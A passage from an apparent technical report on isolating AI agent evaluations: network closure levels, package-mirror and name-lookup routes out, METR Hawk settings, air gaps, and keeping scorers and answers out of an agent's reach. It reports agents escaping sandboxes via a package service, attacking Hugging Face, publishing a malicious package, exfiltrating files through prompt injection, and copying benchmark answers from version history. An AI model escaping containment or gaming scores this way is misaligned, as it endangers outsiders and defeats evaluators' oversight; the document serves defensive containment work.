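For ExploitGym, the evidence favours Keirstead. The benchmark already came in containers. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *ExploitGym* that they supplied no specialised tools for analysing or exploiting vulnerabilities, so agents had a reason to install some. But evaluators can predict most of those tools, and *CyberBinGym* shows that debuggers and program-analysis software can be included in the images beforehand. *CyberBinGym* still has a proxy with an outside connection, although it restricts what the agent's containers can reach.

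Keirstead's replacement would be hard to run at OpenAI's scale. People could not answer package requests from tens of thousands of agents, and an AI agent that answered them would be another target for manipulation. A snapshot prepared in advance avoids both problems. GitLab's limits would reduce the damage from a compromised proxy, but public registries also accept uploads, and Claude published a malicious package to such a registry in one of the Irregular incidents.

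OpenAI has since moved closer to its critics' position. It now uses technical controls to block high-risk workloads from the internet, whether directly or through another service, except for a cached web service that specific workflows need. Other research workloads need case-by-case approval to fetch live pages through that service. OpenAI originally argued that some research needs outside material, and the new rules still allow for this, but outside access is no longer a general feature of the platform.

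### Data, documentation and services

Packages are the easiest dependencies to find because installers list them by name. The log of the first run will also show any data files the program downloads. Evaluators should save these files, record their hashes and mount them read-only so that one run cannot alter the data for the next. They should also open every link in the task description, because someone who already knows the material may write the reference solution without following the links.

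Documentation is easy to forget for the same reason. Whoever wrote the invoice repair task knows how pandas handles time zones, but an agent may want to look it up. Small base images often leave out manual pages to save space. Including the manuals for the installed versions is a small addition, and it keeps an agent from losing time on a failed lookup that the evaluators would have allowed.

If a task involves a live service, such as a database or a website, evaluators can run a simulated version on a closed network. In ExploitGym, the agent attacks a target program running in a separate container. Agents can crash or alter the target, so Wang and colleagues provide a controller that restores it to its original state on request. In CyberBinGym, the agent's containers reach the target through an internal network, and the target has no connection to any outside network.

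A simulated service has to support everything the task requires. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to publish a post on a simulated social media site and give it a specific update time. The site's interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, obtained administrator rights and changed the time, and the training system rewarded it. A reference solution that used only the site's interface would have failed and exposed the omission.

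Live web search is the hardest dependency to replace because nobody can predict every page an agent will want. BrowseComp-Plus, a 2025 benchmark, uses a fixed collection of documents instead. Every agent searches the same material, and a search next year can return the same results as one today. Evaluators can also inspect the documents and remove any that contain the benchmark's answers. OpenAI's stored copy of the web contained such answers in the case of 20 September.

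A fixed collection tests a narrower skill than live search because the agent does not have to deal with pages that change or disappear, and evaluators have already chosen the documents. A small collection can make the answer too easy to find, so it also needs plausible documents that do not contain the answer. If a necessary document is missing, the question is impossible to answer. Evaluators can check for missing documents by answering each question from the collection alone and recording which documents support the answer.

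### A benchmark that runs fully offline

STEMBench shows how these pieces work together. *Benchmarking LLM Abilities on Postdoc-Level Natural Science Problems* (Avanesyan, Boldyrev et al., 2026) presents twelve research problems from particle physics, astrophysics and neuroscience. In one, the agent must work out the magnetic field on the Sun's surface from measurements of sunlight. The models run on their developers' servers, but the agent's sandbox has no network connection.

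Each scientific field has its own container image with every package preinstalled. The agent learns from the task description that it can use only these packages and which ones are relevant, so it doesn't waste time trying to download others. Each task's data takes up 0.1 to 12 gigabytes. The harness mounts the data read-only and gives the agent a separate folder for its work.

A configuration file assigns each data file a role, such as training data, test input or ground truth. The harness copies only files with a public role into the sandbox, and the ground truth stays on the host computer. A second file records checksums, which are hashes for detecting changed or damaged data. Checksums matter most for the physics tasks, because the set-up process has to download the original datasets from outside websites and prepare them. The agent then runs offline, but a team that builds these tasks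 from the original sources still depends on those sites. Avanesyan and colleagues have also archived the prepared data, which removes that dependency as long as the archive exists.

Eight tasks come with their own collection of papers and notes, and tools for searching and reading them. Avanesyan and colleagues rejected internet access because an agent could look up the problems' published solutions instead of doing the science. All their reported results come from agents without the search tools, so they don't show whether the collections are a good substitute for a library.

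Every task also has two programs that produce reference scores. One solves the task without specialist knowledge, and the other reproduces a published expert method. Avanesyan and colleagues ran both from start to finish on a single workstation and confirmed with tests that the scorer gives the expected results. The expert scores help readers tell whether a task that models fail is hard or broken. In a task about predicting how a simulated brain responds to stimulation, the best model averaged 0.31 out of 1, while the expert method scored 0.72.

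The workstation run shows that a solution exists, but not that one fits within the agent's limits, which include an hour of working time. Running the expert method in the agent's own container, under the same limits, would be a stronger test. It might also have caught a hardware dependency that was missing in the pilot study and that a log of downloads would not show. The pilot took place before the team fixed the containers' access to the graphics processor, and Avanesyan and colleagues suspect that this problem cut some runs short.

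### When something is missing

The main risk of a closed environment is that it lacks something the task needs. An agent with an open network would download the missing file and continue. In a closed environment, even a skilled agent will fail the task, and its score will reflect the evaluators' mistake.

An agent may also respond to an impossible task by testing the limits of its environment. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible spreadsheet task, which referred to files on Google Drive that the agent could not reach. After working on it at length, the agent tried to break into the package service, one of the few tools available to it. Four days later, another agent could not reach a protein database file it needed, so it used the package service to leave a note asking other agents to upload the file. OpenAI's timeline lists that note as the first post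 on the agents' original message board. After OpenAI rebuilt the package service in July, agents started a new board, which they used during the attack on Hugging Face.

Not every agent reacts this way. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after deciding that they could not exploit the vulnerability in an ExploitGym task. More rarely, agents that reached the same conclusion looked for a different flaw to attack. Evaluators should give agents an approved way to report that something is missing and should read those reports, because an agent that stops and explains the problem reveals a fault in the test without putting anyone at risk.

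It can be hard to tell an impossible task from a difficult one. ExploitGym warns that some of its vulnerabilities may not be exploitable, and some of its tasks have no reference solution because writing one is so difficult. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

If each discussed task counts once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one that some model had solved. Agents that could not solve their assigned task clearly produced most of the board's traffic, or at least chose most of its subjects.

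The figures do not show that the 198 tasks are impossible, and a better model or a longer run may solve some of them. In May, Wang and colleagues reported that all their runs together had solved 239 tasks and left 659 unsolved. OpenAI's count implies that its models have now solved 700. The two counts may define a solution differently, but the gap is so large that many tasks that looked impossible in May must have been solvable.

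The figures also do not show that impossibility caused the misconduct. An agent that solves its task quickly has little reason to explore, while one that is stuck keeps working and has more time to find the message board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets also took part more often, so the 93% figure could reflect difficulty, time spent, or both. A better test would give agents the same budget on two sets of tasks, one with known but difficult solutions and one with no solution, and compare how often they left the permitted environment.

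According to Greenblatt's summary of the METR and Redwood Research investigation, within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked across the benchmark, and they then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. The lack of a legitimate solution cannot fully explain those further attempts.

The 198 tasks are also of little use for studying missing dependencies, because there is no evidence that a missing file or package makes them unsolvable. The two cases from May are more useful, because in both the agent lacked a specific file and misused the package service to try to get it. Two cases cannot show how common this is, but OpenAI accepts that such faults are hard to avoid in large training runs, where small configuration errors and unstable infrastructure can make a task unsolvable.

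Evaluators can find many of these faults by reading failed runs. Bercovich finds it suspicious when several agents give the same wrong answer, or when a small change, such as a different package version, sharply shifts the pass rate. A task that becomes very easy once someone fixes a bug was probably hard because of the bug. If nobody can produce a reference solution, evaluators should report the task separately and plan for agents that try to get around it.

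### What it costs to build and store

Building such an environment mainly takes people's time. Bercovich reports that some Terminal-Bench tasks took months of discussion and well over forty hours of work by an author and a reviewer. Contributors have spent thousands of hours developing and reviewing hundreds of tasks. These hours include work on the instructions and tests, so only part of them went into the environments. The invoice task would take far less time, because its few dependencies are all well known.

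Old or unusual software takes more work to package. *ExploitBench* (2026), another test of how well agents can exploit vulnerabilities, reports that the developers of an earlier benchmark found that setting up environments was a major bottleneck. For ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues had to rebuild hundreds of programs and fix failures caused by missing dependencies, incompatible build tools and leftover files from earlier builds.

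Some candidates never become usable tasks. Wang and colleagues collected 403 vulnerabilities in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser and kept 185 (46%). Each had to build at the vulnerable version and show the bug when run. The build-failure rate for this group is therefore at most 54%, since the rejected candidates also include bugs that did not reproduce. At that rate, a team that needs 100 tasks of this kind would need to collect more than 200 candidates.

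Storage is cheap by comparison. *CyberGym* (2025), a benchmark of 1,507 tasks based on real software vulnerabilities, needs about 10 terabytes of disk space for all its environments, or nearly 7 gigabytes per task. At an assumed two cents per gigabyte per month, that would cost about $200 a month. Moving the images may be a bigger burden. Sending a 7-gigabyte image to 1,000 machines transfers 7 terabytes, although machines that already hold part of the image fetch only the rest. Benchmarks with similar dependencies can save space by sharing a base image, as STEMBench does within each scientific field.

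Upkeep is harder to predict. Even when an image is frozen, a new graphics driver or container version on the host computers can break a task that worked the month before. Evaluators therefore need to rerun the reference solutions after every change to those computers. Repairs to the tasks themselves can also make earlier scores incomparable with later ones, as happened when Avanesyan and colleagues revised several tasks after their pilot study. A team that updates its images should keep the old versions for as long as it wants to compare new models with old results.

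AI models can do some of the work. Wang and colleagues used Claude to write inputs that triggered known vulnerabilities, then checked each one by hand. Bercovich considers AI very good at reviewing tasks, but warns that tasks get worse when their authors also let AI answer the reviews. Rebuilding an image and running the reference solution are easy to automate because each clearly passes or fails. Deciding whether an agent has everything it could reasonably need still takes someone who could do the task themselves.

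## Closing the network, from an allowlist to a true air gap

When an environment contains everything a task needs, evaluators can restrict its network without breaking the task. They can choose among five levels, from an open, logged connection to machines with no outside connection. The stricter levels close more routes out of the sandbox, but fewer evaluations can run under them.

### Five levels of closure

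At the loosest level, the agent has open internet access and the evaluators log what it does. Logging can't prevent harm unless someone reads the log during the run and can end it. This level is for tasks that depend on the live world. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent had to take an iPhone app through Apple's submission process, using real email, GitHub and developer accounts. Setting up the virtual machine, logging, accounts and agent permissions took about eight hours of work and $50 in model fees. That agent had an ordinary task and little reason to attack anyone. An agent told to break into computers needs much closer supervision at this level, as AISI's tests in July showed.

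The second level, an allowlist, protects everyone who isn't on the list, but the agent can still do whatever the listed destinations let a visitor do. Allowlists are suitable for coding tasks that need a package repository and for security tests against a target whose owner has agreed to take part.

Two identical allowlists can differ greatly in strength, depending on what enforces them. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a grading scheme called the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, which scores each boundary from 0 (no enforcement) to 4. A boundary scores 1 if a program in the sandbox can ignore it, as with a proxy setting that programs aren't forced to follow. It scores 2 if the program can't get around it from inside but an operator could reconfigure it, and 3 if the operating system's kernel enforces it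 irreversibly. A score of 4 means the forbidden resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox.

At the third level, the agent can contact only services that the evaluators run, and none of those services has an outside connection. This level suits office tasks and simulated hacking targets. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, runs imitations of email, scheduling and customer-record systems outside the sandbox. The agent reaches them only through designated tools, and each service keeps its own log of every request. *ClawEnvKit* (2026), which generates similar tasks automatically, runs them in containers without internet access. It also makes the imitation services return errors on a quarter of calls to test how agents cope with unreliable systems.

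Internal services can still have flaws, carry messages between runs, or reveal more to the agent than the evaluators intended. In *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox whose only permitted connections were internal proxies to language models, and asked it to find out where it was. The agent identified AISI and worked out an employee's full name from network settings and security certificates. It identified the cloud provider from hardware identifiers and system version strings. One request to a model service returned the names of more than a thousand fine-tuned models, from which the agent worked out a history of AISI's research. An agent that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so such leaks can spoil a score even if nothing leaves the sandbox. Removing every clue may not help, because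 an unusually empty environment also looks like a test, as AISI points out.

The fourth level removes the sandbox's network interface, the physical or virtual device through which a computer sends traffic. The agent's commands then can't reach even a neighbouring container over the network. The harness can still send commands to the sandbox and read their output, and the sandbox may share folders with other containers. Many coding and data-analysis tasks can run this way, including the ABS interpreter task and the invoice repair task.

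Evaluators who use Inspect can lose this protection by accident. According to AISI, Inspect's automatically generated Docker configuration turns the network off, but a custom configuration replaces it completely. Docker Compose, which reads these files, gives containers outbound internet access by default. Someone who writes a custom file only to give the sandbox more memory must also turn the network off in that file.

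At the strictest level, the model, harness, sandbox and scorer all run on machines with no connection to outside systems, and people carry the tasks in and the results out. An agent then has no network route to the outside, but it can still attack the machines inside the gap or find answers stored on them. This setup suits the most dangerous tests, if the evaluators can run the model themselves. Inspect has an option for such machines that checks that the necessary images are present before any run starts. Some installations also download helper programs when they are first needed, so evaluators have to download those before disconnecting.

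### How a permitted service extends the agent's reach

Suppose a sandbox can contact only a package mirror, and the mirror can contact the internet. An agent that can make the mirror send a request can reach the internet too. It may do this through an ordinary feature, such as fetching a missing package, or through a flaw that nobody has discovered. Evaluators can't list the undiscovered flaws, so they should assume that a capable agent can use any connection the mirror has.

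The same reasoning applies to each system the mirror contacts, and to each system beyond that. An agent could reach anything connected to its sandbox through a chain of systems, however short the sandbox's allowlist is. Evaluators can stop tracing a chain at a service with no onward connection, or at an outside party that has agreed to the risk.

An allowed service can also let data out without forwarding any traffic. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a case in Cowork, a product in which Claude works with a user's files inside a virtual machine. Cowork's allowlist had to include Anthropic's own model service, which also stores files. An outside party showed that hidden instructions in a document could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on that service. The proxy allowed the upload because the service was on the list.

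Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is better understood as a "capability grant", because it gives the agent every function available at that address. The company now checks who is making each request as well as where it is going, using a proxy that accepts only requests with the login token issued to that virtual machine. Anthropic also notes that the widely used isolation software it relied on held up, while the allowlist proxy it wrote itself failed.

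Evaluators therefore need to know what each reachable service can contact, what it lets a client do, and who else uses it. They are most likely to overlook services they don't think of as part of the task.

Many programs depend on name lookup, and few evaluators add it to an allowlist deliberately. A lookup server that forwards unfamiliar names to the internet also forwards any text an agent puts in those names. OpenAI overlooked such a server in its training run of 20 September. Removing name lookup is safest, but if programs need it, a local server can answer for a short list of names and forward nothing.

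Cloud control services may give an agent another way out of the sandbox. A machine rented from a cloud provider can often contact an internal address that returns information about the machine and issues temporary login details for the provider's other services. An agent with those details might be able to read stored data or start new machines outside the sandbox. Removing general internet access may leave this address reachable, because it belongs to the provider's internal network.

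Storage shared between runs can undermine their network isolation. A run with internet access can download a file and leave it where a run without access will find it. Writable shared folders on the host computer carry a further risk. AISI warns that an agent could use one to change the configuration of later runs and give them more privileges, so Inspect blocks these folders by default.

### When the model runs on someone else's servers

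A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers, so the harness has to stay connected to those servers throughout the run, even if evaluators cut the sandbox off from the network.

That connection also carries whatever the agent has read, because the harness sends the conversation, including any file the agent has opened, to the model's developer at every step. An outside evaluator with a secret test therefore reveals its tasks to the developer. No network setting can prevent the developer from training on those tasks, so the evaluator has to rely on its promise not to.

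An outside evaluator that wants a true air gap has to obtain the weights or take the test to the developer. Developers have good reason not to hand over the weights, because anyone who copies them has the model. If the evaluator takes its tasks and scorer to the developer's site, it has to trust the isolation the developer built or get permission to inspect it. The British defence and security think tank RUSI (2026) treats outside evaluators' access to closed models as a security risk in itself. A developer may therefore want to isolate the model from the evaluator as much as from the internet.

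Open-weight models, which anyone can download, avoid this problem. AISI's Engineering Playbook, a guide to its evaluation infrastructure, covers calls to outside model providers in one part and hosting the largest open-weight models on supercomputer-scale hardware in another. An air-gapped test of a large model needs that sort of hardware inside the isolated network.

A hosted model may have tools that run on its developer's servers, such as web search or code execution, and these can work even when the sandbox is fully cut off. Their results come back with the model's ordinary output. The sandbox's rules don't apply to these tools because they send no traffic from the sandbox. In the ABS task, for example, a model with hosted search could look for a published version of the feature it was supposed to write. METR's *Isolation Levels* advises evaluators to treat enabling such a tool as granting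 network access.

METR's evaluation platform, Hawk, can reject model requests that use hosted search or page fetching. It can also reject requests that refer to an image or file by its web address, because the developer's server would have to fetch it. These restrictions apply only if Hawk's operator has enabled them and the evaluators run the whole evaluation with the right settings and credentials. Evaluators on other platforms should at least list the hosted tools each model can use and turn off any the task doesn't require.

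### Isolating the host computer

Network rules protect outsiders only while the agent stays inside the sandbox. An agent that breaks out onto the host computer can use the host's connections, even if its container had no network interface. Evaluators therefore also need host isolation, a barrier between the agent's code and the computer that runs it.

AISI classifies sandboxes on three separate axes. The tooling axis covers which tools the model has and whether it can execute code. The host axis covers whether it could escape the sandbox or damage the underlying computer, and the network axis covers which outside systems it can contact. AISI's own tests in July were strong on the host axis but had almost no protection on the network axis.

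An ordinary container shares the host's kernel, so an agent that exploits a serious flaw in that kernel may gain control of the host and every other sandbox on it. gVisor, an open-source sandboxing program, puts a substitute kernel between the agent and the host's kernel, so an attack written for the host's kernel hits the substitute instead. A small virtual machine, or microVM, has its own kernel, and an agent that takes over that kernel is still inside the virtual machine and needs another flaw to get out.

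Many sandbox escapes don't require an unknown flaw. AISI instructed models to escape from sandboxes that contained configuration mistakes common in the real world, such as containers with excessive privileges, and the models frequently succeeded. The results are little evidence of how often a model would try to escape unprompted, but they are a good reason not to rely on a hastily configured container for a cyber evaluation.

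OpenAI's account of July shows how host and network isolation can back each other up. On 9 July, two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. One of them then tried to reach the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. If the virtual machine had enforced those controls, the agent could probably have removed them. The agent later found a way around them through the package service.

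Companies often install security software on a host to watch for suspicious programs, but it can't see inside a virtual machine. After Cowork's business customers complained about this, Anthropic began letting their administrators retrieve event logs after the fact, which it concedes is not the same as live monitoring. Evaluators who move to virtual machines therefore need to collect records from inside each machine or at its boundary.

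None of Hawk's hardened sandboxes can use a graphics processor, so a task that needs one has to run in an ordinary container. For these tasks, METR suggests compensating with other measures, such as removing internet access, monitoring the agent more closely or requiring human approval of its actions.

### METR's settings as a worked example

Hawk runs Inspect evaluations on rented cloud machines. According to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, a Hawk sandbox can by default contact only the other containers in the same run and a name-lookup server. The harness, which METR calls the runner, has open outgoing access because it has to call the model and install packages. The sandbox never receives a key to the model service.

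Hawk offers evaluators two isolation levels. At `standard`, each task's files determine what the sandbox can reach. At `strict`, the evaluators set the limits for the whole evaluation, and Hawk won't start a task configured for internet access they haven't granted. This protects evaluators who run other people's tasks, because a setting in one task can't open the network without their approval. `strict` also removes special privileges from the containers and normally runs them under gVisor or in a microVM.

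For the invoice repair task, evaluators who wanted the agent to be able to download Python packages could write:

```
isolation:
  level: strict
  allow_domains: [pypi.org, files.pythonhosted.org]
```

On most deployments with hardened sandboxes, requests to these two sites go through a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy accepts only exact site names, so permission for one site doesn't extend to its subdomains. It lets the agent read from a site but rejects requests that carry more than one byte of content, which blocks ordinary uploads. An exception for GitHub and two similar sites lets the agent copy a code repository but not send changes back. If a site requires a password or key, the proxy can add it to the request, so the agent never sees it.

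These rules would have made it much harder to publish a malicious package, as Claude did in one of the Irregular incidents. But METR warns that an agent can still send data out by putting it in the web address it requests, and that some sites take action in response to a read request. If the packages were already in the image, evaluators could remove both risks by deleting the `allow_domains` line.

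Hawk covers most of the levels of closure:

| Level | Hawk setting | What the agent can still reach |
|---|---|---|
| Open internet | `strict`, with `"*"` as the allowed domain | Any public site; whether Hawk logs the connections depends on the type of sandbox |
| Allowlist | `strict`, with each site named | Those sites, normally for reading only |
| Internal services only | `strict`, with no sites named and several containers in the task | The task's other containers |
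| No network interface | `strict`, with no sites named and a single container in a microVM that has no network card | Nothing over the network; the harness can still send commands in |
| Physically separate machines | None | Not applicable, because Hawk depends on cloud services |

Whatever network settings the evaluators choose, Hawk blocks the cloud provider's metadata and identity services and the private network that METR's own infrastructure uses. It also prevents one run's containers from contacting another's. METR cautions that these guarantees don't automatically carry over from the cloud version to other sandbox providers. A team that tests an evaluation with Docker on a laptop therefore gets weaker protection from the same task files.

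At `strict`, Hawk refuses to start a run if it can't apply one of the required controls. This is sensible because a sandbox that silently falls back to a weaker setting looks the same as a strong one until an agent tests it. But a control can be active and still permit the wrong destinations. METR tells evaluators to read back the final list of permitted destinations before a sensitive run, since Hawk doesn't yet check the list by trying to escape the sandbox.

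### OpenAI's rules after July 2026

Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI ran its agents in containers. Besides the package service, some workloads could use a web cache, an internal service that fetched and stored web pages. OpenAI says this setup balanced security and usefulness, given how it understood the threat at the time.

OpenAI's new rules require high-risk code to run in virtual machines. Two separate layers restrict network access, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster of computers. It has also added controls to stop a workload or compromised service from changing its own network boundary. If the layers are as independent as OpenAI describes, an agent that takes over its virtual machine still faces a firewall it doesn't control.

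OpenAI bans internet access for high-risk workloads but makes an exception for a cached web service. The earlier web cache was meant for reading pages, but it also let agents send data. In May, agents in an unrelated research workload used it to write to outside accounts with login details they had found online, and to set up a relay to other websites.

The exception is much safer if the service returns only pages that OpenAI has already stored. OpenAI seems to intend this for high-risk work, since it mentions live fetching only for other workloads. A cache that fetches missing pages on request is a caching proxy, with the same transitive path.

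OpenAI published its rules in August, and the September incident was an early test of them, although it involved a training run rather than a cyber evaluation. OpenAI had already written that workloads shouldn't have alternative routes through shared services. That principle was sound, but OpenAI had not yet applied it to the name-lookup server.

### What blocking the web does for scores

Closing the network can also make a score more accurate, because many benchmarks have answers published online. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Scale AI, 2025) examined AI systems with web search on three question-answering benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. For about 3% of the questions, the systems found a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face with the correct answers.

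When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. If accuracy falls by at most 15 percentage points on 3% of a benchmark's questions, the overall score falls by less than half a point, which is small but could change the order of two closely matched models. The researchers also found signs that answers had leaked from other sources, so blocking one site wasn't enough.

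These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The systems in the 2025 study came across answers while researching a question, whereas newer agents sometimes look for the answer key itself. Anthropic reports that Claude models have worked out which benchmark they were taking and decrypted its answers. OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved in the July attack and found that the great majority of cheating usually consisted of finding answers on public websites or in version history, the record of earlier changes to a program's code. Neither company's account includes the effect on a benchmark score, so the half-point estimate has no good current equivalent. The effect could be much larger on tasks whose complete solutions are online.

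Blocking the web removes only the first of the two routes OpenAI mentions. The second, version history, is often inside the sandbox with the code the agent is supposed to change. If the ABS task came from a real project and the evaluators copied its full history, the agent could find the finished feature without network access. An allowlist can leave a similar gap, because Go package repositories distribute complete programs as well as libraries. An agent allowed to download Go packages might also be able to download a newer version of the interpreter.

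For tasks with public solutions, evaluators should therefore cut off web access entirely and inspect what they have put in the sandbox. Blocking known answer sites one by one works poorly because anyone can post another copy. A test of web research can use a fixed collection of documents instead of the live web.

### Does a dangerous test need a full air gap?

After OpenAI disclosed the July attack, Rafe Pilling, director of threat intelligence at a research unit of the security company Sophos, told IT Brew that such a test belongs "completely air-gapped away from the internet" (*OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos*).

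Pilling's argument is strong because the agents were looking for flaws that nobody knew about. Such a flaw in a software boundary could let them through, but they can't send traffic over a connection that doesn't exist. OpenAI also had its own models' weights, so it didn't face the obstacle that stops an outside evaluator from building a true air gap. ExploitGym included its target programs, and its tasks didn't require the agents to contact anyone on the internet.

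A less drastic change might have prevented the attack. Coder's chief executive argues in TechRadar that a properly configured sandbox would have led to a very different outcome, and he gives OpenAI's network boundary 2 out of 4. He had only OpenAI's early public statements to work from, and he describes the proxy as running inside the sandbox when it was a shared service outside it, but his main point still holds. OpenAI's direct network controls stopped an agent that had already taken over its virtual machine, and the agent then went through the package service. Without that service, the agents would have lost the route they used to reach Hugging Face.

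The agents might still have escaped. They had already broken into a virtual machine and two versions of the package service, so they would probably have kept searching, and a connected research cluster has many other services to try. A physical gap makes the most difference in this situation, because an agent that escapes from a virtual machine on an air-gapped host can reach only the other machines inside the gap, while on a connected host it may need only one more flaw to reach the internet.

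A full air gap is therefore a reasonable requirement when a developer tests how well its own most capable model can attack software with the model's safeguards off. The developer can put the weights on separate machines, and the possible victims have not agreed to take any risk. The air gap still needs careful handling, because someone has to bring in new tasks and software and take out the results. Even a brief connection for an update would remove the protection if an agent had left a program running on the machines.

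Outside evaluators of hosted models cannot meet the requirement without the developer's help. They can get close by using a microVM with no network interface, turning off hosted tools, and placing a separate firewall around the host that permits only the harness's connection to the model. The sandbox then has no sanctioned route to the internet, so an agent would have to exploit flaws in both the virtual machine and the outer controls to get there. If the evaluators think a model could find both, they should ask to run the test on isolated machines at the developer's site.

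Most evaluations are much less dangerous. An agent that repairs an invoice program doesn't need internet access once the required packages are in the image, and a sandbox without a network interface is easy to set up. Requiring a physical air gap for such a task would exclude nearly all hosted models and add almost no safety.

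## Keeping the scorer and the answers out of reach

An agent without a network connection can still get a false pass if the evaluators leave the answers or the scorer inside its sandbox. Oracle isolation requires that the agent cannot read the answers, change the scorer or its tests, or influence the scorer through what it submits.

Suppose the evaluators of the invoice repair task cut the network but put the hidden tests in the sandbox. The agent can read the expected monthly totals and write a program that returns them but works only for those invoices. If it can also edit the test files, it can change the totals until the broken program passes. File permissions could prevent the agent from reading or editing the tests, but the scorer still has to run the agent's program. If the tests and the program run in the same process, the program can interfere with the reported results. The agent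 needs no network for any of this, so even a physical air gap would not protect the score.

### Where evaluators leave answers by accident

Answers usually reach the sandbox along with material the task needs. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects, gives the agent a project's code as it stood before the fix. In 2025, users of the benchmark found that its containers also held the project's later history, where agents could find the fix.

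*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions a more recent case. The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model, claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but the model had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the version history. Without those answers, its score would be about 61%. It might have solved some of those tasks without copying, so its true score probably lies between the two figures.

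Version history is only one of the places to check:

| Where the answer is | How it gets there | What evaluators can do |
|---|---|---|
| Version history | The project's repository records the finished repair as a later change | Copy in only the starting files and begin a new history |
| Later package releases | A package snapshot or mirror includes a newer version of the program under repair | Leave out releases made after the task's starting point |
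| Caches | Someone ran the reference solution or the tests while preparing the image, and the tools kept copies | Build the final image from a fresh container that has never held either |
| The scorer's memory | The scorer loads the expected values into a process that also runs the agent's code | Compare results in a separate process outside that container |
| Derivable secrets | A secret string follows from something the agent can read, such as the task's name or a fixed random seed | Generate a new random secret for each run, outside the sandbox |

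Caches are easy to miss because nobody puts answers there deliberately. To find missing packages, the builders of the invoice environment ran the reference solution and the hidden tests several times in containers. If they had saved one of those containers as the final image, compiled copies of the tests might have stayed in its cache.

Secrets that an agent can derive are harder to find, because searching the sandbox for the secret itself turns up nothing. In ExploitGym, for example, a correct flag stopped being proof of a break-in once agents could produce flags without breaking in. A reference program can also leak, as it did in OpenAI's task of recreating a software library.

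Cleaning the sandbox doesn't help if the answers are public. Wang, Li and colleagues found that the public repository for NetArena, a benchmark of network-management tasks, contained every question and answer for one part of the benchmark. Evaluators who want to publish a benchmark should therefore withhold the questions they intend to score.

### How much a leak adds to a score

Suppose an agent's true success rate is 40%. The answers are within reach in 10% of the tasks, and the agent uses them in half of those. A copied answer raises the score only on a task that the agent would otherwise have failed, which is the case for 60% of tasks. The measured success rate is then:

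40% + 10% × 50% × 60% = 43%

If an agent's true success rate is *p*, the answers are reachable in a share *r* of tasks, and the agent uses them in a share *u* of those tasks, then its measured success rate is *p* + *r* × *u* × (1 − *p*).

This calculation assumes that every copied answer passes. It also assumes that leaks are equally common in easy and hard tasks, and that the agent is as likely to copy when it could have solved the task as when it could not. The last assumption is doubtful because an agent that is stuck has more reason to look for the answer. The measured rate would be 45% if all the copying happened on tasks the agent would have failed, and 41% if as much of it as possible happened on tasks the agent could have solved without copying.

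Three percentage points would put this agent ahead of an honest one that solves 42% of the tasks. The relative error is larger for weaker agents. With the same leak, an agent with a true rate of 10% would score 14.5%, which could matter in a test for the first signs of a dangerous skill.

Evaluators who have estimated *r* and *u* from the transcripts can work backwards to the true rate, but the result depends on the same assumptions. Removing the leaked answers and rerunning the affected tasks is usually better.

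### Scoring in a second container

The standard remedy is to score the agent's work in a second container that the agent has never touched. For the invoice task, this takes six steps:

1. The harness halts the agent's whole sandbox. Waiting for the model to say that it has finished is not enough, because a program it started in the background could still be changing files.
2. The harness copies out only the files that the task asks for, in this case the program's source files. It rejects links to other locations and files of an implausible size. Everything else the agent changed stays behind, including installed packages and test settings.
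3. The harness starts a clean scoring container from a fixed image, with its own tools and no network connection.
4. The scorer checks that the submitted files have the expected names and formats. It reads data files strictly as data and never runs their contents as code. If a file fails the check, the scorer records a failed submission.
5. The scorer runs the repaired program on the test invoices and compares the resulting totals with the expected ones.
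6. The harness saves the score and the logs, then destroys the container so that nothing in this submission can affect the next one.

Copying only the expected files can penalise honest work, because an agent may have installed a library or changed a settings file that its program needs to run. The task description should therefore state which files will be copied and what software the scoring container has.

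The fifth step needs the most care because the agent's code runs again. The scoring container should hold the test invoices but not the expected totals. The harness can collect the program's output and compare it with those totals outside the container. For the ABS task, the container would receive the expression `"abcdef"[::2]` and return a string, which the harness would compare with "ace". The modified interpreter could then return a wrong string, but it could not read the expected one or report its own pass.

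A second container therefore makes it much easier to hide the answers and protect the scorer, but evaluators still have to handle the submission carefully.

### Scoring during the run or only afterwards

Some evaluations have to score the agent's work while it is still running. *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies how agents improve with feedback they receive during 134 tasks, each of which runs for at least 12 hours. Each task has a work image, which gives the agent the task materials and some tests of its own, and a judge image with the hidden tests. When the agent submits code, a server on the host computer copies it into a temporary judge container, runs the hidden tests, returns only the feedback that the task allows, and then destroys the container. The agent can keep working while it waits.

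*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent no official score until it has finished. The agents must build other agents for business tasks, such as checking suppliers' invoices against contracts. When an agent submits its product, the harness saves its files, halts its container and removes the environment where it worked. The harness starts the evaluation environment, which contains the hidden data, only after these steps.

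The harness must stop the agent's old environment before starting the evaluation environment because both use the same network address. Otherwise, a background process left by the agent could reach the hidden data at the address it had used throughout the run.

Halting the agent before scoring is safer for any task that doesn't require official feedback, because the agent and the hidden data are never present at the same time. But during scoring, both benchmarks still run something the agent made. AppSci-Bench runs the finished product in the evaluation environment, and EdgeBench runs the submitted code in the judge container alongside the hidden tests.

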